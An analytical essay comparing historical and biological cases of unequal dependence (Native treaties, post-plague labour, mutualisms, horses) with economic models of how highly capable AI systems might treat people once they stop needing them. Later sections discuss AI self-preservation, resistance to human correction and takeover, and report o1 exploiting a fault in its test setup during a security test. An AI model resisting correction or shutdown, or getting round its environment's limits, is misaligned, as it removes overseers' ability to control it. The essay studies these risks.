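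An agent in a better position would have another bicycle to fall back on, or a way of taking this one. Researchers could test the effect of a fallback by guaranteeing one agent a larger and larger sum if the talks failed, as Nicholas and Rai did with their students. They would also have to tell the agent whose interests to serve. An agent told to get the best price will presumably use whatever leverage it has, so the test would be more informative if it left the agent some freedom to be generous.

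## What happened in history and nature when the stronger side stopped needing the weaker?

The bargaining experiments ended within an hour, and most participants had little at stake. History and biology include relationships that lasted for centuries or longer, in which one side came to need or fear the other less. But these changes were not randomly assigned, so other things always changed at the same time.

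### Raid or trade?

In 1790 the United States had little money, no real standing army, and reason to fear an invasion from Canada. Native nations were possible allies and dangerous enemies, and Carlos, Feir and Redish argue in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that these nations held most of the bargaining power. By then the federal government had concluded that buying their land was cheaper than seizing it. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war over a few settlements intruding on Native land would cost taxpayers a thousand times what the settlements were worth, and that the government would always prefer to send troops against the intruders. Eighty years later, the government had stopped making treaties and was fighting a long war on the Great Plains.

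Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, explain the change by what each side stood to gain from a fight. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, sets out their model for two groups that want the same land. Negotiating saves both sides the cost of fighting, but it has costs of its own, and an attacker who negotiates gives up whatever land it would have won. The total gain from negotiating is therefore

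both sides' costs of fighting − both sides' costs of negotiating − what the attacker would win + what the defender would lose

If the total is positive, some deal is better for both sides than a fight.

Suppose settlers could take part of a valley from a tribe by force. The land is worth 30 to the settlers and 25 to the tribe. In a fight, the tribe would lose 10 in addition to the land. Each side would lose 5 by negotiating. If the tribe negotiates and keeps the land, it gains 10 − 5 + 25 = 30 compared with fighting. The settlers' gain depends on how much they would lose in a fight.

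| Settlers' cost of fighting | Settlers' gain from avoiding a fight | Tribe's gain | Total | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 30 | 45 | Settlers would sooner leave the land alone than fight, so they have to buy it |
| 20 | −15 | 30 | 15 | The tribe makes concessions worth between 15 and 30 to avoid a war |
| 2 | −33 | 30 | −3 | War, because no concession the tribe would make is enough |

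The settlers' cost of fighting might fall from 50 to 20 because they have more people or better weapons, and then from 20 to 2 because someone else has started paying for it. If taxpayers pay the other 18, the war is as wasteful as before, but the people who want the land have lost their reason to avoid it.

Anderson and McChesney think a standing army had this effect. Before it existed, settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. Once a permanent army did the fighting, they could pass most of the cost to the public. The army also created a class of soldiers "whose personal welfare increases with warfare", as quoted in the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*. Adam Smith similarly argued that a governing class may hold on to colonies that cost the nation money.

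The broad pattern of treaties and battles fits their account. From 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations each decade than it fought battles against them, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. Over the next three decades battles outnumbered treaties, and after the Civil War the number of battles rose sharply while treaty-making stopped. A regression from Anderson's later book, reported in Birzer's *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (2017), attributes almost 11 additional battles a year to the Mexican War of the 1840s and about 25 to the Civil War.

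### Was it the army?

These counts are weaker evidence than they look. Friedman (2014) says there are no reliable estimates of how much fighting took place. A count of battles also leaves out much of the violence. According to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*, American settlers in the 1780s did not consider it a crime to kill Indians, even peaceful ones.

The fall in the number of treaties to zero partly reflects a change in legal procedure. The United States ratified about 368 treaties with Native nations between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*, and Congress ended the practice in 1871. Carlos and colleagues explain that the House of Representatives resented having to pay for agreements that only the Senate had approved. Afterwards the government kept acquiring land by statute and presidential order.

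Treaties were not always free exchanges, either. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains describes a buyer's market after 1812, in which poor and harried Native nations rarely had any option but to sell their land, and officials often got their consent by fraud or duress. Wood (1992) concludes in *The elasticity of force* that the government used its military superiority to push down the price of land. Deals like these belong in the middle row of the table, where the two sides keep the peace but one is worse off for it.

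Spirling (2014), in *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, used the wording of around 600 treaties and later agreements from 1784 to 1911 to place them on a scale from mild to harsh. Words like "peace" and "friendship" indicated milder terms, while words like "relinquish" indicated harsher ones. The end of treaty-making in 1871 made little difference. Terms had already turned harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger and the tribes weaker. Spirling concludes that when one side has overwhelming power, the particular institutions matter little to the weaker side.

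An army that grew up in the 1840s cannot have caused what happened in the 1820s. The United States had also accepted a standing army well before then, a change of mind that Windisch (2018) dates to a disastrous defeat by Native forces in the Northwest Indian War of the 1790s. And the army did not always serve the settlers. George Washington, fearing a war, ordered it to evict Americans from land that treaties guaranteed to the tribes, though more kept coming.

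Anderson and McChesney could still be right about the later violence. A shift in power could have made treaties harsher in the 1820s, and a larger army could have turned harsh treaties into war a generation later. But the regression can't separate the effect of the larger army from the effects of everything else that changed after the Mexican War. The United States had just claimed a vast territory full of nations it had never dealt with, prospectors were rushing to California, and railway companies soon wanted a route across the Plains. The army probably made war more likely, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

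Americans stopped needing Native nations as allies and fearing them as enemies, but they wanted Native land more than ever. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870. Carlos and colleagues find that a county's land was more likely to change hands when settlers moved into the county next door, even if few had reached the county itself.

Where fewer settlers wanted the land, weak communities sometimes held on to it. When officials urged the Native communities of Michigan to move west, only 651 of about 8,000 people went. The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms, and prospectors found gold on their territory. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there, but the army still marched the Cherokee to Oklahoma. A weaker party seems to be in most danger when it has lost its leverage and still has something the stronger party wants.

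Signed treaties did not protect Native nations in California. In 1851, more than a hundred nations agreed to give up about 66 million acres and keep 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties and kept them hidden, and the nations lost their land without compensation. Senator Weller of California said that once mining the reserved land became profitable, the whole army could not keep white miners out. This was a commitment problem, because the government could not have made its own citizens respect the treaties even if it had wanted to.

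### When labourers became scarce

The Black Death made English landlords more dependent on the weaker side, their labourers. The plague killed between a third and a half of the population in 1348 and 1349, leaving landlords with as much land as before and far fewer people to work it. Parliament responded with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which capped wages at their pre-plague level and strengthened an earlier order requiring people without work to accept it when offered.

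The law bound employers into a coalition, which had the same weakness as the growers' coalition against the miller. Every landlord wanted the others to hold wages down, but each could attract workers by quietly offering more. Courts fined many labourers, and the king's forces crushed a large revolt in 1381, but wages still rose. By the mid-fifteenth century a labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague, and by 1500 serfdom had almost disappeared from England, although Parliament had never abolished it.

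In much of Europe east of the Elbe, however, landlords who were also short of labour bound their peasants more tightly to the land during the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries. The historian Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that population could not explain why east and west diverged, and that western peasants did better because their villages were better organised to resist. Other historians think he gave too little weight to differences in the plague's severity and to the later boom in grain exports, which made eastern estates more profitable.

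In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky explain why theory alone can't settle whether a labor shortage leads to more coercion or less. A shortage makes each worker's output more valuable, so employers gain more by forcing people to work, but it also gives workers better places to escape to, which makes them harder to hold.

Suppose a lord can hire a labourer for 5 sacks of grain a year, or hold one by force for 7, with 3 going to food and 4 to guards. Hiring is cheaper until a plague doubles the wage to 10. But if nearby towns then start taking in runaways, and the cost of guards rises to 9 sacks, force costs 12 and the lord goes back to hiring. He needs labour just as much in the last two cases, so whether he hires the labourer or holds him by force depends on whether the labourer can leave.

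### Partners that other species have dropped

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a *mutualism*. They measure benefit by survival and reproduction, so these cases don't imply that a plant or microbe intends anything.

Soybeans get nitrogen from bacteria called rhizobia, which live in nodules, small swellings on the plant's roots. The plant feeds them in return. Making usable nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could use to multiply, so a strain that made none might be expected to spread. In 2003, Toby Kiers and colleagues tested what prevents this. They replaced the air around some nodules with a mixture of argon and oxygen, so that normally cooperative rhizobia had no nitrogen to convert. They did this to whole plants, to half of a root system and to single nodules. In each case, the rhizobia that could not supply nitrogen reproduced about half as much as those that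 could. The plants seemed to be cutting off oxygen to the nodules that supplied no nitrogen.

The experiment is good evidence that a stronger partner can keep a weaker one productive by controlling its supplies. It also shows that past service gives the weaker partner little protection, because these bacteria had done nothing differently and the experimenters had taken away their nitrogen. Legumes also form fewer nodules in nitrogen-rich soil, so when a farmer spreads fertiliser, the plant needs its bacteria less and houses fewer of them.

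In *Pathways to mutualism breakdown* (2006), Joel Sachs and Ellen Simms describe three ways mutualisms end. One partner may die out and cause the other to die out too, one may become a parasite, or one may go back to living without the other. The third happened in several groups of flowering plants that once relied on insects for pollination and now rely on the wind. Mohseni cites their review for the claim that mutualisms often break down when one partner stops needing the other.

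The most extreme known case is that of mitochondria, the structures that supply most complex cells with energy. They descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. Some microbes that live without oxygen no longer use them for energy but still keep a shrunken version. One likely reason is that mitochondria also help build iron-sulphur clusters, small components that many proteins need to work.

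In 2016 Anna Karnkowska and colleagues reported that *Monocercomonoides*, a complex single-celled organism, has no mitochondria. They searched the genome of a sample from a chinchilla's gut and found none of the genes that mitochondria need. They did find a different set of genes for building iron-sulphur clusters, which the organism's ancestors had apparently acquired from bacteria. They infer that this new pathway came first and made the old partner, the mitochondrion, dispensable. Nobody saw this happen, but a related microbe has the new pathway and still has a remnant of the mitochondrion, which fits that order.

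The cell lost its mitochondria only after it stopped needing them for two separate things. Nearly all other complex cells still have theirs, so a partner that meets several needs can last an extremely long time. But it may not keep much independence, and the longest-lasting relationships between very unequal partners are closer to ownership than to trade. Mohseni points out that most mitochondrial genes moved into the host cell's nucleus, which put the host in control, and that domestication also gives one partner great influence over the other's reproduction.

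### Horses and tractors

The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915. They pulled ploughs and wagons and hauled city deliveries, and roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland grew their feed. By 1960, after tractors and motor vehicles had taken over nearly all of this work, about 3 million were left.

Most owners had nothing against horses, but as farmers bought tractors they had less reason to breed replacements, and many sold their horses for slaughter. Horses were as strong in 1960 as in 1915 and could still have pulled a plough. But a horse eats whether it works or not, and the land that fed it could now grow food for people.

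The number of horses later recovered to about 7 million, mostly because people like riding, racing and showing them. A horse today may well have an easier life than a carthorse had in 1915. If so, the average horse became better off after people stopped needing horses, even though the number of horses fell disastrously. Anyone who cites this case as a warning or a comfort should specify whether they mean the welfare of the average horse or the size of the population.

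### Who kept their protection?

Retired people show that a group can be protected after its work is no longer needed. About 35 percent of Americans aged 65 and over were poor by the official measure in 1959, compared with around 10 percent in recent years, and public pensions account for much of the improvement. But retired people still have some leverage. They vote, and the workers who pay for their pensions expect to grow old themselves. Their protection has lasted partly because it gave them a new source of power. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in 2003 that Social Security, the American public pension, made older people more politically active by giving them the means to take part and something to defend.

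In 1940 and 1941, the Nazi state gassed about 70,000 disabled patients from hospitals and care homes. Officials justified the programme partly by what the patients cost to keep. Bishop Clemens von Galen condemned it from the pulpit in August 1941, warning that if the state could kill people for being unproductive, nobody would be safe in old age, and neither would soldiers who came home disabled. Hitler stopped the gassings that month, though historians disagree about how far Galen's sermons caused this. Doctors went on killing patients by starvation and drugs.

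In the United States, by contrast, disabled people won enforceable rights. In 1977 protesters occupied a federal building in San Francisco for more than three weeks, until the government signed rules against discrimination, and a much broader law followed in 1990. Economic usefulness can't explain why one state killed severely disabled people and another gave them rights. The American protesters had votes, courts, a free press and allies who brought them food. Galen's argument appealed to the same concern that Carol has when she watches how Ana treats Ben because she may be next. It works on people who know they could become disabled.

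Animals are a cleaner test because they can't vote and no taxpayer expects to need the same protection. By the 1950s, hunters were rounding up wild horses in the American West to sell as pet food. Velma Johnston, a Nevada secretary, campaigned against this for two decades, many schoolchildren wrote to Congress, and in 1971 Congress protected the horses as part of the nation's heritage. The horses had no leverage, and the hunters could make money by killing them, but they were saved because some of the people who held power cared about them. The law covers tens of thousands of animals, a very small fraction of the working horses that had disappeared.

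Protection of this kind can also give way when it becomes expensive. In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped a nearly finished dam in Tennessee because it threatened a small fish called the snail darter, which the Endangered Species Act protected. The next year Congress exempted the dam from the Act. (The fish survived, largely because biologists had moved some of them to other rivers.)

### How far do the analogies reach?

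A single case can refute a sweeping claim. *Monocercomonoides* shows that even a very old partnership may not be safe, and the wild horses show that the strong sometimes protect those they don't need. Cases can also reveal conditions that a simple model leaves out, such as whether the weaker party can leave or who pays for the fighting.

We can't estimate from these cases how often the weaker side fares badly, because people are more likely to record the cases they find interesting. Historians write more about conquests than about neighbours who were left in peace, and biologists were bound to report the one complex cell without mitochondria before the many that still have them.

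Each analogy also has limits. Natural selection can't make promises or foresee losses, so the case of the soybean and its bacteria isn't evidence about whether an agent that can do both would keep its word. The horses never bargained with anyone. Human conquerors and governments are closer to the parties in this debate, but they were made up of people who aged, fell ill, needed one another and sometimes married into the weaker side. Most of the protection that continued after the weaker side stopped being useful came through these people, who felt sympathy or feared ending up in the same position. A stronger party whose members could never become old, sick or poor might still feel sympathy, but it would not have that fear.

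## Does trade still protect people once AI systems do not need them?

A highly capable AI system could be a stronger party of this kind. Many people who write about AI put their hopes in mutual need instead. They argue that both sides will gain by cooperating as long as AI systems depend on people.

AI systems currently depend on people for nearly everything, including mining metals, building chip factories, running power stations and deciding what the systems should work on. This dependence has shrunk most in software. Thompson (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that its employees gave repetitive, well-defined programming tasks to its coding agent, and Anthropic as saying that its own agent could work continuously for several hours (*Some economics of artificial super intelligence*). Both companies were describing their own products in mid-2025, and newer systems can do more. But even a system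 that wrote all its own software would need people to repair the power lines, unless robots could do it.

### Can people stay useful to a system that is better at everything?

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that most people could still have well-paid jobs even if AI one day does every task better than they do. He relies on *comparative advantage*, the principle that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. For example, a venture capitalist may type faster than any secretary, but he hires one anyway because typing would take time away from making deals.

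*Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which Smith reposted in 2026 with some clarifications, uses a doctor as its main example. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by seeing a patient for an hour, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces only $200 of value by seeing the patient for an hour. Together they produce $2,200 if the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, but only $1,000 if the AI sees the patient and the doctor has nothing else to do. So it makes sense to employ the doctor, even though the AI produces five times as much value at her job.

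This works only because computing power is scarce. If there were enough for both tasks, AI would do both and produce $3,000. Smith replies that there will never be enough, because the more AI there is, the richer society becomes and the more it will pay for AI's most valuable work. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* adds a physical reason. The gates on today's chips are about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, so the article concludes that density can improve only 140-fold. That seems too low, because shrinking transistors 140-fold in both length and width would fit nearly 20,000 times as many into the same area. A limit on transistor size also doesn't limit the number of chips.

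Smith himself sees a serious exception. People and AI both need energy. Suppose the doctor needs $20 worth of energy to live and work for an hour. If chips are scarce, nobody can turn that energy into more AI, and she can easily afford it. But if chips are cheap and easy to make, and the same energy could run an AI that produces $500 of value, the AI's owner will outbid her. She then can't pay for her food, even though medicine is still her comparative advantage. Smith accepts that it could then make economic sense to starve people to make more AI. He points out that farming companies already use most of the Colorado River's water, and that households nearby sometimes run short.

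He thinks this outcome is unlikely for AI. Chip factories keep getting more expensive although energy prices have changed little, which suggests that something other than energy limits the supply of chips. He also expects governments to step in, and in 2026 he called for laws to stop data centres from using too much of the energy and land that people need. So his case for human jobs depends on either chip-making or the law limiting AI.

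A comment under *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if AI can replace a person while using fewer physical resources than the person needs to live, people have a comparative advantage "only in theory". *Why I’m Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* adds that even where some human work stays valuable, comparative advantage doesn't predict how many people will have such work or what it will pay.

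Smith also assumes that people own the AI systems and receive what the systems earn, and one of his worries is that people could lose that ownership. A system that kept its own earnings and did not care about people would employ them only if their work was worth more to it than the resources they used.

### What would people's help be worth?

Mohseni works out when people's help would be worth that much. In his model, people and an AI system divide one unit of resources. People get a share x and the system gets the rest, 1 − x. (He doesn't claim that AI systems want things in the way people do. A system's "preferences" in the model only summarise what it reliably does.) Five other quantities matter:

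- κ is the system's capability, or how much it produces towards its own goals from each unit of resources.
- θ is its independence, the fraction of that productivity it would keep without people's help. It runs from 0 to 1.
- x̄ is the share of resources that sustains people's work and the institutions and infrastructure the system relies on.
- γ is the damage people could do to the system if talks failed, as a fraction of the most it could produce.
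- α is its care for people, from 0 if it has none to 1 if nothing else matters to it.

People's welfare from a share x is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are in their hands. Each extra bit of resources helps them less than the one before. Before AI, people had all the resources and a productivity of 1, so their welfare was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. AI makes people more productive too, so they now need a smaller share to live as well as they used to. Mohseni calls this share x_h. Suppose that AI raises s to 4. Then x_h is 0.25, because 4 × 0.25 = 1. Suppose also that x̄ is 0.1. (These numbers, and those worked from them below, are illustrations of Mohseni's formulas and not his own estimates.)

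A system with no care for people can take everything and work alone, which produces κθ. Or it can leave people a share x of at least x̄ and keep their help, which produces κ(1 − x). It gains from their help only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ

People are better off than before AI only if x is above x_h. So both sides can gain only if some share is at least x̄, above x_h and below 1 − θ. Such a share exists exactly when

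θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

In this example, the larger of x̄ and x_h is 0.25, so exchange can keep people above their old standard of living only while θ is below 0.75.

| Independence θ | Largest share the system would leave people | Their welfare at that share, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 152% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 137% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 100% |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 71% |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 52% |
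| 0.95 | No share is worth paying for their help | Whatever the system leaves them |

The condition does not depend on capability κ, because κ multiplies what the system makes alone and what it makes with help by the same factor. A system a thousand times as capable as another would pay people the same share if both systems depended on them to the same degree. Similarly, a surgeon can be more skilled than any nurse and still need one to operate.

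Comparative advantage establishes only that people add something, so that θ is below 1, not that they add enough to live as well as before. In the table, when θ is 0.85, people's help is worth up to 15 percent of the resources to the system, but they need 25 percent to maintain their standard of living. If people would get even less without a deal, both sides would still prefer to make one, so people might keep working for the system while becoming steadily poorer.

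Mohseni assumes that θ will rise as systems become more capable, but doesn't claim to prove it. He allows that new tasks for people might keep appearing, so the dependence need not end. He also points out that exchange can work even when θ is high, if x_h and x̄ are small enough.

The shares in the table are the most that people could get. How much they actually get depends on bargaining power, which in Mohseni's model includes advantages such as patience and speed. A system with all the bargaining power would give people only what it takes to keep them working or what they would have if talks failed, whichever was more. In this example, a share of 0.1 keeps them working, so they could end up with about half their old welfare even if the system could do nothing without them.

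Mohseni traces one path on which an AI system's independence (θ) and bargaining power rise together. People could in principle be better off than before AI until θ reached 0.67, but on this path they become worse off than before once θ reaches about 0.34. He invented the path as an illustration, so it can't be used to predict dates. But it suggests that the relationship could leave people worse off while AI systems still depended on them heavily.

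The damage people can do, γ, adds to what the system will give up. People can stay above their old standard only if x_h is below 1 − θ + γ. Once the system is fully independent, γ must be above 0.25, so people would need to be able to destroy more than a quarter of the most the system could produce. A system that holds back only because it fears damage would do better if there were no people. Mohseni therefore doesn't count this relationship as mutually beneficial, even if it is peaceful.

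### How much care would have to replace need?

When θ is 1 and people can do no damage, the system gives them resources only if it cares about them. Leaving them the share x_h costs it κx_h of its own output, to which it gives a weight of 1 − α. It also gives people their old welfare of 0.63, to which the system gives a weight of α. The gift is worthwhile only if

α × 0.63 > (1 − α) × κx_h

Rearranging gives the minimum care for any bargain that leaves people better off than before:

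α > κx_h / (κx_h + 0.63)

If the system has all the bargaining power, it needs to care about people more than this minimum. It will give them resources only until the next small amount would be worth more to it than to them. The first resources help people a great deal and later ones help less, so a system may care enough to give them a little but not enough to give them a quarter of the resources.

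| Capability κ | Minimum care | Care needed if the system has all the bargaining power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The figure of 0.98 depends on the units, because a unit of the system's output has no natural equivalent in human welfare. If we measured output in units a hundred times larger, the most capable system in the table would have a κ of 1 and need care of only 0.28. The trend matters more than any single number, because in any fixed units the care needed approaches 1 as κ grows.

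The trend in turn depends on what Mohseni calls *insatiable goals*. With such a goal, as the system becomes more capable, another unit of resources becomes more and more valuable to it compared with what that unit is worth to people at their old standard of living. Proving as many theorems as possible might be an insatiable goal, but keeping one city's trains on time would not, because a system's getting better at that job wouldn't make extra steel more valuable to it.

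Mohseni solved the model for thousands of combinations of assumptions. Where the system was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could harm people a lot in a conflict, the median care needed was 0.98 if the value of its goal grew with capability. If it didn't, the median was 0.51, which is still well above zero. The figures depend on the ranges he chose for his assumptions, so they aren't probabilities.

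With economic growth, AI systems might have to give up little to support people. If people's productivity rose a hundredfold, from 4 to 400, along with κ, x_h would fall from 0.25 to 0.0025, and the minimum care would still be 0.28 when κ was 100. Mohseni accepts this, but he doubts that it can continue without limit, because people need land, food and energy, and technology can reduce those needs only so far. Growth also wouldn't give a system with no care a reason to support people, because it would still get nothing in return for the smaller amount it gave up.

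Some people may need the system's care much sooner than others. Mohseni computes an example in which 5 percent of people control something the system depends on, such as chips. That group stays above its old standard without any care until θ reaches about 0.92, while everyone else already needs a care level of 0.81 when θ is 0.5. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes everyone else has less bargaining power and more to lose in a conflict. If they equaled the small group in both respects, they would need no care when θ is 0.5. Humanity as a whole could therefore seem to have plenty of leverage even if most people had very little.

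### Would a selfish system still leave people something?

The economist Henry Thompson reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In his model, a superintelligent system gives no weight to people's welfare and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc. If they can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by putting up with it, the system will buy the zinc instead of stealing it. Thompson then considers three situations in which people are too weak to punish anything.

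In one scenario, several AI systems compete, and people can move some of their production to a rival if the local system takes too much. In another, a single system rules everyone. For this scenario, Thompson draws on the political economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1993 that a ruler with a lasting hold on a country has an *encompassing interest* in what its people produce, because whatever makes them poorer also leaves him less to tax. Such a ruler will tax people but leave them enough to make working next year worthwhile.

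The same condition covers both cases. Let S be what the system gets this year by taking everything, T what it gets each year by taking only part, and s what it gets each year after it has once taken everything and people have moved away or lost the will to work. (The letters S, T and s had other meanings in the earlier models.) If δ is the system's discount factor, the same reasoning as for the farmers shows that it does at least as well by taking part if

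δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

The right side is what the system gains this year by taking everything, and the left side reflects what it loses later. If S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10, then 90δ must be at least 60, so the system needs a discount factor of at least about 0.67. Thompson expects a digital system to be very patient, because it can have backup copies and no natural lifespan.

The condition also has the same weakness as the farmers' condition. Suppose the system acquires robots that can run the mines. After it takes everything and people stop working, it still gets the zinc the robots produce, so s rises.

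| What the system gets each year after taking everything (s) | Discount factor it needs in order to hold back |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 | no discount factor is high enough |

When s reaches 40, the system loses nothing by ruining people, and a long lifespan doesn't change that. Competition between systems doesn't protect people either, because rivals will compete for people only if they want what people make. Thompson mentions in a footnote that even a system that is better at making zinc might want people to make it, because its computing power could be more valuable in some other use, such as engineering for space travel. This is comparative advantage again, so Smith's exception about energy applies.

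Thompson's third situation looks worse for people because the system meets them only once and so has no future taxes to protect. He adapts a 2007 study by the economist Peter Leeson of trade between producers and bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule. The producers' best defence was to have little worth stealing. If people make only enough to live on, a raid gains the system almost nothing. To get more, it has to pay them in advance. People then have a reason to deliver what it paid for, because otherwise the system will take what little they have.

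The system will pay in advance if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If buying people's output is worth E to it, and ignoring them and using its effort elsewhere is worth I, its discount factor between payment and delivery must be at least I/E. If E is 50 and I is 30, the minimum is 0.6. If ignoring people is worth just as much as buying from them, so that I is also 50, the system won't pay at all.

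Payment in advance protects only what people haven't made yet. Thompson is right that nobody can steal refined zinc while the ore is still in the ground, but a system that wanted the land or the ore could take it without waiting for people to do anything. The protection also depends on people being free to stop working. Hume's powerless creatures could not refuse to serve, and an owner who can force people to work does not need to pay them first.

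Thompson argues that a patient slave owner would feed, educate and care for its slaves whenever this increased what it could extract from them. He thinks self-interest would protect them from pointless cruelty. He may be right, but protection from pointless cruelty is a much lower standard than Mohseni's, which is whether people are better off than before AI. The two models therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. A system that takes most of what people produce and leaves them just enough to keep working would avoid Thompson's catastrophe without making people better off than before AI.

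According to Thompson, people face the worst outcome only when they can't punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is impatient. But in all three situations the system still wants what people produce. Thompson treats a self-sufficient system separately. He says it would have little reason to steal but might harm people as a side effect of its activities, much as a factory pollutes a river. People might then pay it to stop, and he argues that the worse the harm, the more reason they have to find a way to pay.

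People can have a reason to pay an AI system to stop harming them but be unable to do so. Suppose a system's pollution costs people 1,000 and stopping it would cost the system 10. People would gladly pay 500, but they need to offer something that is worth at least 10 to the system and that it can't make or take for less. A fully self-sufficient system may have no use for anything they have.

### Would a system that needs nothing leave people alone?

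Matthew Barnett's *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024) argues mainly for giving AI systems legal freedoms so that they can pursue their goals openly. Mohseni takes from Barnett a more general reply to pessimists, that a system which no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If people want only food, shelter and other things to consume, satisfying them takes few resources, and a system with limited goals would gain little by depriving them.

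In the orchard example, Ben risked losing more than Ana's business only because she had a use for his lane. If she had no use for it, she would leave him alone even if she didn't need, fear or like him. Mohseni agrees that people would keep their old standard of living after trade ended if a system could get everything it wanted without taking anything of theirs.

This is most plausible for a system with modest goals. Even then, Mohseni thinks people may want not only to consume but also to be able to correct the system, which it has reason to resist if correction would keep it from its goal. Suppose control makes up a quarter of people's welfare, and full control would give them a 50 percent chance of changing what the system does. By his formula, a system that had all the bargaining power and was fully achieving its goal would need a care level of at least 0.67 to accept this. If the chance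 were only 10 percent, it would need about 0.29. So people who want a real say over a system can't rely on its goals being modest, and the more effective their control is, the more the system has to care about them to accept it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues against a similar hope, that superintelligent systems won't bother with Earth because the solar system is so large. Only about 0.000000045 percent of the Sun's light falls on Earth, according to MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), so a system that surrounded the Sun with solar panels would lose very little energy by leaving a gap for us. But $77 is the same share of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect him to send that much to a stranger.

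Yudkowsky does not expect people to be able to buy Earth's sunlight from an AI system. Arnault might value a cookie at more than $77, but he won't pay $77 for one if he can get it more cheaply elsewhere. Similarly, people would have to use the sunlight to produce more of what the system values than the system could produce with it. Yudkowsky adds that comparative advantage assumes the workers will go on existing. Europeans could often have traded with Native Americans, but the land was sometimes worth more to the Europeans than anything its owners could make on it.

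Yudkowsky's argument is strong for a system that doesn't care about people at all, because it would have no reason to give up even a tiny amount of resources for them. The argument is much weaker for a system that cares slightly. If that sliver of sunlight were all people needed to live as well as before, Mohseni's formula would require a level of care below one ten-millionth when κ was 100, rising to about 0.42 only when κ reached a billion. Yudkowsky says that whether Arnault wants to spend the $77 matters far more than how rich he is. The disagreement is then about whether developers can make a system care even a little in the right way, which Yudkowsky thinks they can't do with present methods.

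He also expects systems to keep seeking more resources. He argues that if a company built a system that went to live in the woods with one solar panel, the company would consider it a failure and build another. As evidence that training for hard problems produces persistence, he cites a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model had to break into a program and retrieve a piece of text, but a fault had stopped the program from starting. o1 found a second fault in the test setup, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy output the text. This shows a system working very hard at a task people gave it, but it is weaker evidence that the same system would seek unlimited resources, since a persistent system can still have a goal that can be completed.

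A system can also have a reason to harm people even if it wants nothing they own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that an AI system is likely to try to preserve itself, because it can't achieve most of its goals if it no longer exists. Since people might switch it off, it might try to end its dependence on them and then make sure they could never disable it, in the extreme case by eliminating them.

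Barnett's reply, as Mohseni reports it, concerns need rather than the fear at issue here. Ana still feared Ben after she bought her van, but she had no way to remove the danger he posed. An AI system that could remove the danger people posed to it might do so, which is the same temptation that worried Eisenhower. It would also have less reason to hold back once it no longer needed people's work. So a system that has stopped needing people but still fears them may be more dangerous than one that needs them or one that has nothing to fear.

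Bengio and colleagues accept that people could make a mutually beneficial deal with a self-preserving AI system that was useful to them but too weak to overpower them. They expect such a deal to last only until the system could take over. They think an invasive species is a closer comparison than a predator, because companies are designing AI systems to do the things that people do. They note that a predator would run out of food if it hunted its prey to extinction. An invader that competes with a native species for the same living space doesn't depend on that species and can drive it out without attacking it.

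How well the comparison fits depends on what AI systems and people would compete for. AI systems don't eat grain, and a system that takes over a person's job hasn't yet taken anything the person needs to live. But both need energy, and data centres and solar panels need land. Bengio and colleagues point out that people are driving many species to extinction without intending to. Most of those species threaten no one, and they are dying out largely because people use their habitats for other things.

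## Could promises, law or trained-in concern replace need?

People still have some leverage over AI systems because they can decline to build more capable ones. They could use that leverage now to get protection that would last after the systems stop needing them. Writers have suggested getting a promise from the systems, putting people and AI systems under the same laws, and training the systems to care about people.

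### A promise in exchange for growth

Mohseni models the choice in two periods. In the first, people reach an agreement with an AI system that still needs them. After that, they can either halt development, which keeps the agreement in force, or let the system become more capable and independent, then bargain with it again.

Suppose the system doesn't care about people at all, and the other values come from one of Mohseni's examples. Under his formulas, the first agreement gives people about 62 percent of the resources. Their welfare rises from 0.63 before AI to 0.84, and the system produces 0.76 units towards its own goal. Further development would make the system fifty times as capable. But if it also made the system fully independent, the system would have no reason to agree to anything, and people's welfare would fall to about 0.13. People therefore halt development, and the system's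 output stays at 0.76.

Both sides would have done better if the system had been able to bind itself to leave people a fifth of the resources. People's welfare would have been 0.86, because AI would have made those resources more productive, and the system would have produced 80 units. Mohseni proves that if a system can commit to a later share, people will halt only when no share would have been better for both sides than halting. This is the problem of Fearon's rising country again, except that people can stop the other side's rise without a war.

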